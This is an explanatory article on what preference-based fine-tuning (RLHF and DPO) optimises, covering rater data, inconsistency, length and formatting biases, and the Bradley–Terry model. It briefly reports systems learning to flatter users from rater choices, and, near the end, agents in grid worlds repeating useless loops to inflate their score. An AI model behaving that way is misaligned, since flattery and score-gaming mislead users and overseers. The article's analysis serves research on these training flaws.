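# What preference-based fine-tuning methods such as RLHF and DPO actually optimise

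## How language models are trained on human comparisons

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a trained language model so that it gives more answers of the kind people preferred in comparisons. A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Companies that make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train such a program further until it answers requests usefully, and they use comparisons towards the end of this training. A rater, who may be a paid worker or a user, reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Training then makes answers like the marked one more probable, usually by one of two main methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a separate model to predict raters' choices, then trains the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. Direct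 preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves.

Developers train language models on records of human comparisons that have the same form as this invented example. A user plans to put their savings into a friend's café and asks a chatbot whether the plan is good. Answer A asks whether the user has seen the café's accounts and says the main risk is losing the savings if the café closes. Answer B praises the plan. The developer shows both answers to 100 raters, and 70 of them pick B.

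### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts it to predict better. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the amount of text as 32 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 33 trillion for the larger. A model at this stage continues text, and the continuation may not be an answer. Given the café question, it might produce a sensible reply or three more questions like those on a personal-finance forum, since a web page could plausibly go on either way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from this difference between predicting web pages and following a user's instructions. It describes InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built from its earlier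 GPT-3, and gives enough numbers to follow the remaining stages closely.

The next stage is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts (the text users submit), and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, and used about 13,000 prompts for this stage, some from customers and some the contractors wrote. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, describes the gain from this stage as answers in the right shape. After this stage, the model answers the café question with a reply addressed to the person who asked.

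Imitation only works if somebody can write the good answer. Judging answers is much easier than writing them, which is why developers collect preferences at all, according to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from a course on post-training. So the developer draws several answers to the same prompt from the imitation-trained model and asks raters to compare them. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. The raters had not written most of these prompts. OpenAI asked them to infer what the user intended and to skip the request if they could not tell.

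OpenAI's raters also disagreed often, with any two agreeing on about 73% of comparisons. The café example has a 70–30 split, so two raters picked at random would agree on it only about 58% of the time. That makes it more contested than a typical pair, but not implausibly so.

The *policy* is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. Preference training shifts the policy so that replies resembling answer B become more or less likely, without storing B itself. The *reference model* is the model before preference training, usually the result of the imitation stage. Developers keep a frozen copy of it to limit how far the policy moves. The *reward*, written r, is a number that says how good an answer is according to whatever does the scoring.

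RLHF uses a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts which answer raters will choose. OpenAI made one by taking an imitation-trained model, removing its final layer so that it output a single number instead of text, and fitting that number to the raters' rankings. (The formula that links scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model.) A reward model fitted to the café record would score B above A. In the training loop that follows, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI ran this loop on 31,000 customer prompts for which it collected no human judgements. No rater reads the answers produced in the loop, so the reward model applies whatever it learned from the raters, including a preference for praise if the 70 clicks reflected one, to questions on other subjects.

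Training subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the reference model. A weight, written β, sets the penalty's strength. The reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those the raters compared, and without the penalty the policy could drift towards strange text that happens to score well, or collapse onto a few stock replies.

DPO leaves out both the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. It makes the largest changes on pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order. Of the 100 café judgements, 70 would raise the probability of B relative to A, and 30 would do the reverse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* and showed that it has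 the same objective as RLHF, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The reward is implicit in the mathematics, so no separate model has to compute it.

Companies seldom run this process just once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production systems in which developers keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies, so that the chatbot from one round produces the answers that raters compare in the next.

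### Who makes the comparisons

Paid workers still make some of these comparisons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic writes that it engages crowd workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Lambert writes that a typical contract for preference data is worth about $500,000, and that much of the data in the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. The two sides agree on detailed instructions for the raters, but these are rarely published, which makes it hard to tell what the raters' choices mean. OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT were an exception. Lambert calls the collection of this data the most opaque part of post-training.

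Users also supply comparisons. ChatGPT has shown people two replies side by side and asked which they like better. Many products also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which rate a single answer. In an undated overview of its privacy practices, OpenAI lists its sources of human feedback as AI trainers, red teamers (testers who try to make a model misbehave), employees, and users whose settings permit it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, states that the company may train on chats in which a user has pressed a feedback button. It does not specify the stage of training, so it does not establish that every rating is used as preference data.

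Other comparisons involve no human choice. A developer can ask a language model to judge which of two answers is better, which is cheap at scale but may carry over the judge's biases. A developer can also use a rule. In Lambert's example, the developer samples one description of the ocean with an instruction to write in lowercase and one without, and a line of code confirms which is in lowercase. A cruder rule is to label the larger model's answer as preferred. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 such pairs in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The "preferred" answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the "rejected" ones from a model with 0.6 billion. Mathematically, DPO treats such a pair exactly as it treats a considered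 human judgment, so the "preference data" a developer reports using may not record anyone's preferences.

### History

The method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train for goals that people recognise when they see them but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a backflip. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a reward predictor to these choices and trained the policy to maximise the predicted reward. The backflip took about an hour of human time. Across the main experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, which made the method practical because reinforcement learning takes far more trials than anyone could watch.

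Other researchers then applied the idea to text, first for continuing passages in a given style and for writing summaries. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to nearly every kind of request customers made of GPT-3. Their best-known result is that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They specified that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO a year later and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO removed the reinforcement learning loop, which was unstable and required more computation.

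### The place of preferences in 2026

The leading laboratories describe some of what goes into post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, but do not publish what share of it is based on preferences. Anthropic's European disclosure lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training text for Claude Opus 5. In its October 2026 model reports on the newer Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) says post-training aims to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour matches the values in its constitution, a document of written principles. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI mentions data from users, human trainers and researchers, and says it trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning.

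Olmo 3, which has an open training recipe, is trained by imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment that used the first two stages, with 2.1 million imitation examples and 150,000 preference pairs, so about one training item in fifteen was a comparison. That share is a poor guide to how much the comparisons affect the model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, found that performance peaked at different amounts of preference data for different kinds of task. It also found that the gains depended on a strong contrast between the two answers in a pair, so a small set of high-contrast pairs can have more effect than a large set of low-contrast ones.

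The clearest change since 2022 is the growth of checkable rewards, where a program tests whether an answer is right, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or a piece of code. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method as RLHF's objective with the reward model replaced by the check. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference training entirely for reasoning and agent work of this kind (agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps).

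Human preferences are still used for questions that no program can check when they are asked, such as whether the café is a good home for someone's savings, but even there human comparisons are becoming less central. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward model. It writes rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain, and trains the language model to judge answers against them. The company reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations. A rubric might give credit for naming the main risk, in which case answer A could win whatever 70 raters thought. Someone still has to decide what goes in the rubric, and the model learned to judge partly from people's verdicts, so human judgement remains part of the process, but at a different point and with fewer people involved.

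### Four candidates for what is optimised

Suppose a developer trains a model on the café record using RLHF or DPO, and the training works as intended. One might think the finished model would better serve any of four things.

- Raters' choices. The model gives the answer that people like these 100 would pick, and B wins by 70 to 30.
- Users' wants, where a want is what a person would choose now, with what they now know. The user may be hoping for encouragement, in which case B serves the want. Or they may have asked because something about the plan was bothering them.
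- Users' informed preferences, meaning what they would choose if they knew the relevant facts and consequences. If the accounts show a café losing money every month, a user who knew this would probably rather have had answer A.
- Users' welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. The savings matter to it and so does the friendship, and philosophers disagree about what else does.

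The data contain only raters' choices. Inferring what users want from those choices requires assuming that raters guess it correctly. Inferring users' informed preferences also requires assuming that users already know the relevant facts, and inferring their welfare requires assuming that well-informed people choose what is good for them.

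## What a rater's choice records

In the café example, 70 raters clicked on answer B, and the developer stores each click the same way, as a preference for B over A on that prompt. One rater may have pictured a nervous friend who needed encouragement, another may have applied a written rule about helpfulness, and a third may have skimmed both answers and picked the friendlier one. Training treats all of these clicks as equal evidence that B is the better answer.

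### Judging on someone else's behalf

Paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions, so their choices are usually guesses about what someone else wants. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses may be wrong. Raters also make these guesses under rules set by the developer.

In its published rules for InstructGPT, OpenAI asks raters to look for answers that are helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer uses clear language, addresses the question the user meant to ask even if they worded it badly, and does not ramble. A harmless answer avoids bad real-world advice, among other things. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually take priority over helpfulness, but raters should prefer an answer that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless if the subject is not high-stakes. The high-stakes subjects listed are loan applications, therapy, and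 medical and legal advice. In borderline cases, raters should ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help.

Answer A does well under these rules, since B praises an investment without asking about the accounts. But OpenAI wrote this version of the rules for its final evaluations. While raters were producing the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. A rater who thought the café user wanted encouragement could reasonably pick B under the training rules and A under the evaluation rules, without changing their mind about either answer.

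OpenAI also first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. It substituted narrower checks, such as whether the answer contained violence or denigrated a protected group. The dropped question was the one most closely related to people's welfare, but raters could not answer it from the text alone.

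OpenAI screened candidate raters by comparing their rankings with those of its own researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement, so the raters' choices partly reflect what the researchers thought a good answer was. The screening may not have made much difference. A second group of raters, hired without the test, agreed with one another slightly more often than the first (77% against 73%) and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

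A ChatGPT user who picks between two replies to their own question doesn't have to guess what the asker wants, as a paid rater does, so their click is better evidence of what users want. It may be worse evidence of quality, because the user has no instructions and no particular reason to read both replies. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote, and warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully. The café user also didn't know whether the plan was sound, which is why they asked. A paid rater with twenty minutes and an instruction to check the facts could come closer to the user's informed preference than the user's own click does.

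### Choices with no settled preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dispute the assumption that both kinds of click report a preference the person already has, drawing on sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave nearly unrelated answers. Survey researchers call an answer a *non-attitude* when the person has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A form that requires a click on A or B will collect non-attitudes as well as real preferences.

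A *constructed preference* is a judgement a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people can choose one option over another, yet give the rejected option a higher value when they have to put a number on each. A café rater who has just read about somebody losing their savings might notice the risk first and pick A. The same rater might pick B after an afternoon of curt, unpleasant chatbot replies. Both judgements would be sincere, but neither would help the developer much in predicting what the rater would say next week.

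Raters can also interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. A rater who takes it to mean supportive may pick B every time, so repeating the question would not expose the difference. To the developer, this would look like a disagreement about the answers rather than the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend correcting the instructions in such cases, and distinguishing these cases from those where groups of people value different things.

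*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that people can be only weakly committed to these choices. In its experiment, fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot answers, picked the better one and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, the new page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

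The original clicks may still have reflected real preferences. Participants saw the swapped answer alone and could have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had liked. Some wrote justifications that fitted the answer they had chosen, and 40% showed some awareness that something was off. But the result counts against the common safeguard of asking raters for their reasons, because a person can write a fluent and sincere reason for a choice they never made.

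### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two public datasets. In the first, PRISM, people from many countries wrote their own messages to chatbots and scored the answers from 1 to 100. The researchers found 683 cases where the same person had scored nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

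In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these 44 by hand and attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. A reader could fairly call that reply balanced or evasive. The sorting depends on the researchers' sense of which subjects people could have stable preferences about. It also covers only cases already found to be inconsistent, so it can't be used to estimate how many ordinary clicks are non-attitudes.

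The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of the similar pairs they rated. That figure probably comes from pairs of different answers to the same opening message. It is close to the rate in a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs in the appendix, and PRISM participants scored up to four different answers to each opening message, which produces roughly 40,000 pairs. A rater who scores a good answer and a bad one 15 points apart is rating properly, so the 20% figure is the one to use.

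In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They rated requests, not answers, though developers use similar judgements in safety training. The researchers found seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings, and judged that three pairs made the same request in different words. For those three, each rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

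Some of these contradictions cancel out in the group average, but others don't. On the two prompts asking how to find security flaws in an app, 22% of raters contradicted themselves by more than 30 points, yet the group averages were 48 and 49. On the reactor pair, 24% of raters did so, but the averages were 80 and 65. The wording of that pair had shifted the group as a whole, and collecting more ratings would not have corrected it.

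The paper's most quoted results concern what happens when a developer removes the less consistent raters. For these results the researchers used a different measure, dividing the spread of a rater's scores on one theme, such as self-harm, by the spread of randomly chosen scores from the same person. A low ratio means that the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. When the researchers split the raters at the median, the more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.19 points on average. The researchers also simulated small panels, drawing five raters for each prompt and labelling it harmful or harmless by majority. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the label for 18.6% of prompts.

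The 13 points are the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the raters, although the abstract presents them as the effect of filtering. Dropping one half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points. The appendix reports that 17 prompts changed labels when the panels came only from the consistent half, and 11 did when they came only from the inconsistent half. Some of the changes must therefore come from changing who is on the panel, and the simulation has no randomly chosen half to show how many. The ratio is also an odd measure of inconsistency, because a rater who sees a real difference between a mild prompt and a severe one on the same theme gets a higher score.

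Raters with a low ratio also tend to be stricter (the correlation between the ratio and average harm is −0.65), so a developer who filters for consistency will probably change the verdicts as well as make them more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't easily use these traits to screen raters.

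### What an unstable choice is still worth

Many comparisons, though, are easy. If one answer to a factual question is right and the other is gibberish, almost anyone will pick the right one, today or next month. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, and work on another kind of choice supports it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked about 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over three to five sessions. People changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and were steadiest when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. Choosing between patients differs from choosing between chatbot answers, but the study repeated identical comparisons many times, which preference datasets rarely do.

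A second reply is that an unstable choice still carries information. Someone who picks B three times out of four has a weak leaning towards B, and enough choices will reveal it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree when the person is weighing real considerations differently on different days, but they object to extending the point to people with no leaning or to choices that depend on the wording or order of the options.

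The café record shows why this is hard to settle from ordinary data. Suppose that 70 raters firmly prefer B and 30 firmly prefer A, which gives a 70–30 split. If instead 40 firmly prefer B, nobody firmly prefers A, and the other 60 have no view and click at random, the expected split is also 70–30. One click per rater cannot distinguish these cases, but a second round could, because nobody would switch in the first case and about 30 people would in the second. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items for this purpose, and estimate that a 5% repeat would add $250 to a $5,000 job.

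The harm from unstable choices depends on which pairs they affect. Wu trained two reward models on a public preference dataset after reversing some of the recorded choices. Reversing a random 16% of choices halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers in the smaller model, while the larger model required 33%. When Wu reversed the choices on the 30% of pairs closest to a tie, the signal almost disappeared in both models. This counts against the first reply, because people's choices are also likely to be least stable on close pairs.

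### Length, formatting and tone

Raters also respond to how an answer looks. In the largest recent measurement, *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes between 116 models on the French voting site, adjusting for which model wrote each answer. The figures below are for a difference of one standard deviation in each feature, which is a fairly typical difference between two answers. An answer with more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning after adjustment for other formatting, and 11% higher odds after further adjustment for length and language. Greater length went with 8.3% higher odds, and a more varied vocabulary with 16.8%. The answer's position on the screen made no detectable difference.

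These effects are small for a single vote. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. But the effects add up over many votes, and adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the site's ranking. The adjusted ranking is not clearly better, since Zilinskas and colleagues did not find that it tracked outside tests of ability more closely than the original. A longer answer may be more complete, and bold text can help a reader find the point, so some of what looks like bias may be a preference for answers that are easier to use.

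Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, went back to PRISM and compared answers to the same message. Their figures are points on the 100-point scale, again for a difference of one standard deviation:

| Feature of the answer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 |
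| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature measured, although the survey participants filled in beforehand had not asked about it. Participants also rated longer answers as more factual and informative. Part of this association probably reflects a real preference for longer answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, and 24% of participants asked at least once for more length or detail, against 7% who asked for less. PRISM collected its data in late 2023, when answers were shorter than they are now. The median was 57 words, and an extra paragraph is more useful in an answer of that length than in one of 600 words.

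How much raters favour a confident tone is less clear. *compar:IA* lists confidence among the things that may sway voters, but does not measure it. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. But in Chen and colleagues' own data, cautions and caveats made practically no difference to the score.

The larger numbers come from reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether such models score a correct answer that expresses uncertainty above a wrong answer that doesn't. On a set of school mathematics questions, one 8-billion-parameter model of a widely used type did so only 26.5% of the time, and the best of the five models tested did so 47.1% of the time. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) discusses earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that reward models gave negative scores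 to hedged statements. The models also scored plain statements above emphatic ones, so they seem to reward the absence of hedging more than displays of certainty. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that people's preferences are biased against uncertainty. That is plausible, but a reward model can also acquire biases from its earlier training or from comparisons made by other models, so these results are weak evidence about the raters.

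Raters also tend to favour answers that agree with the user. This tendency is directly relevant to answer B and has its own research literature.

### The rater's passing state

Tiredness, boredom and distress might affect choices too. If they affected each rater differently, the effects would mostly average out over a large dataset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that some effects would not average out, because raters often work for the same contractor, on the same schedule, with the same upsetting material. They suggest that people under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, which would mean more clicks on B in the café example.

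Suppose raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and strain raises the chance of picking the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall rate of picking that answer then rises by 3 points (0.20 × 15), so an even split becomes 53–47. Hiring more raters under the same conditions does not reduce this shift, and it may not add much precision either. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within each group are modestly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

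All of these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the hypothesis on preference raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and it is not known how often these workers also compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing content, and that the choices of raters who share working conditions should shift in similar ways. If choices stay stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis loses support. Checking the link with exposure requires records of what each rater saw and when, which the companies and their contractors hold.

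## Turning choices into a score: the Bradley–Terry model

The café record is a tally of 70 clicks for answer B and 30 for answer A. RLHF needs a score for every answer, including answers that no rater has seen, so the developer has to assume some relation between scores and clicks. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater picks A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

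P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. As A's reward increases relative to B's, this probability follows an S-shaped curve, approaching 100% without reaching it. DPO uses the same formula but computes the reward, r, from the policy's own probabilities.

The idea comes from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of an option varies around an average, and that the person picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at the time. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their version in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer.

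### Fitting the score

To train a reward model, the developer needs a measure of how badly its scores predict the clicks. The standard one, as *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) writes it out, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater made:

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) ]

The loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average loss over all comparisons.

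Suppose the two answers in the café example start with equal rewards. The loss on each click is then 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. Raising B's reward lowers the loss on the 70 clicks for B and raises it on the 30 clicks for A. Each click pushes B's lead over A up or down in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer that wasn't chosen. When the model predicts B 70% of the time, each of the 70 clicks pushes the lead up by 0.3 and each of the 30 pushes it down by 0.7. The pushes total 21 in each direction and cancel, so the lead settles at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, with an average loss of 0.61. A lead of 2 would predict B 88% of the time and raise the average loss to 0.73, higher than the 0.69 for a coin toss.

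The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 0 for A and 0.85 for B fit the clicks as well as 100 and 100.85. Since raters compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own arbitrary zero point, and the comparisons don't show whether B is a better answer to the café question than some other text is to a question about tax. Developers have to set the zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers written by their raters averaged 0.

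### What a lead of 0.85 means

The lead is the choice share written on a different scale.

| Share of raters choosing B | B's lead in reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

So 0.85 measures how predictably raters choose B, not how much good B does, and the calculation doesn't include the user's savings. We can treat the lead as the product of how much better one answer is for the person and *choice sharpness*, written s, which is how reliably people pick the answer that is better for them. A large benefit that people judge unreliably can give the same product as a small benefit that they judge reliably, and we can estimate only the product from the clicks.

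In one invented pair, the answers are identical except that one has a glaring typo, and 95% of raters choose the clean one. In another, the answers recommend different doses of a medicine, and one dose is dangerous. Only 10% of raters know enough to notice, and they all choose the safe answer. The other 90% split evenly, so the safe answer wins 55% of the choices. Its score lead is 0.20, while the lead for fixing the typo is 2.94, nearly 15 times as large.

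Length is a real example of a feature that everyone can see. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports 999 votes in which people picked a winner from two answers of unequal length, and 72% of them went to the longer one. The answers also differed in other ways, but if length were the only difference, that share would give the longer answer a lead of 0.94, which is more than B has in the café example.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, only disagreement and inconsistency in raters' choices show how much better one option is than another. If raters always picked the better option, their choices would show only the order of the options. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not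 if it is 9. In both cases, perfectly consistent raters comparing the outcomes would rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, so their choices couldn't show whether to gamble.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. That is enough for picking the best of several answers to one prompt, where an inflated score gap due to typos is harmless. But RLHF also weighs reward against a penalty, so the size of the gap matters. The ranking can also be wrong. Suppose the dangerous dose comes in a better-written answer, and the raters who miss the danger choose it 60% of the time. The safe answer is then chosen in only 46% of comparisons and gets the lower score.

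### What the formula assumes

Giving each answer one number assumes that raters judge answers on a single scale. *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a pair of answers that seven people compared on several qualities. All seven found the first answer warmer and the second more direct, yet they split 3 to 4 on which was better overall. The second answer's lead would be 0.29, and two nearly identical answers could easily get the same lead. A small lead can therefore mean that the answers hardly differ, or that they differ a great deal in ways that people weigh differently. (Fitting one score to people who disagree raises problems of its own.)

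A single scale also rules out cycles. If raters usually pick A over B and B over C, the formula implies that they usually pick A over C, at a rate determined by the other two. But raters comparing a frank, a kind and a brief answer to the café question might prefer frank to kind, kind to brief, and brief to frank, each by a two-thirds majority. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that one score per answer cannot represent such a pattern. The closest fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

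*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that real preferences violate this assumption. This may matter little in practice, at least for comparisons between whole models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Methods that allow cycles predicted new votes barely better than the Bradley–Terry model, and did worse on pairs of models missing from their training data. Each model's score averages over many prompts, though, so cycles among the answers to one prompt could still be common.

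The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that the noise in people's judgements has a particular distribution and is equally large for every pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from a more general model, and the derivation works only with that distribution. Thurstone's version used a bell curve instead, which gives similar predictions for most pairs. The assumption of equal noise matters more, and Bakshi and colleagues found that it fails on Chatbot Arena. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as lopsided as the scores implied, which turns a predicted 70% into 76%. This is probably because near-copies share most of their features, so people compare them on the few details that differ.

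Preference data often contain two answers from the same model, so Bakshi and colleagues hypothesise that a reward model might similarly exaggerate small differences between similar answers. In an older set of human comparisons of summaries, pairs from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as others, but the effect did not appear in the training portion alone.

Luce's axiom adds that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu objected with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, and his objection also applies to the café answers. Suppose we add B2, a light rewording of B, to the choice between A and B. If B2 has the same reward as B, the formula predicts that A's share falls from 30% to 18%, with 41% each for B and B2. But people who wanted A have no reason to switch to a second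 version of B, so it is more plausible that A keeps its 30% and the two versions of B share the remaining 70%.

When Bakshi and colleagues tested this with language models as the judges, a near-copy did take votes mostly from the answer it resembled. The effect was small, and within individual prompts its average could not be distinguished from zero. The problem arises when raters rank several answers together, as OpenAI's raters did, or when a developer uses scores from pairs to predict choices from a larger set. Raters who see only two answers at a time don't face it directly.

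### Whether people judge rewards or decisions

The formula also doesn't specify what raters are responding to. In the early work on robots and games, researchers assumed that raters preferred whichever of two clips had the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues dispute this. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. The second shows a car escaping an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the larger sum of rewards, because only the second car has hit anything, but most people would prefer the second clip.

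They propose instead that people judge *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. When each action has only one possible result, a clip's regret is the best total reward available from its starting point, minus both the reward collected during the clip and the best total still available from where it ends. The speeding car has high regret because a crash is now likely. The probability of choosing a clip follows the same S-shaped curve as before, with lower regret in place of higher reward.

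To compare the two accounts, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with known payoffs and collected 1,812 choices between short routes from 50 of them. Regret predicted the choices with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. The advantage is modest, the game was simple, and the researchers had excluded participants who misunderstood the task.

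*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows that if people judge regret, a reward model learns the *optimal advantage* of each action, which is how much worse it is than the best action available in the same situation. The best action has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative. The 100 clicks therefore fit two readings of B's 0.85 lead equally well. On the usual reading, the lead describes the reply itself, while on the regret reading it describes what raters expect to follow from the reply, including what happens to the savings and the friendship.

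For a single reply, training is also the same on both readings. But the regret reading makes better sense of how developers train chatbots for conversation. They usually train the model to maximise each reply's score without adding the scores of later replies, which is hard to justify if the score is a reward that accumulates. If the score is an advantage, it already accounts for later consequences, so choosing the reply with the highest score at each turn is correct.

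Treating an advantage as a reward causes problems when a system adds up scores over many steps. The comparisons don't determine which score counts as zero, so a loop of actions that accomplishes nothing may have a positive total, and the system then raises its total by repeating the loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the system does better on score by finishing, even when continuing would be better. Knox and colleagues observed both biases in simulated grid worlds.

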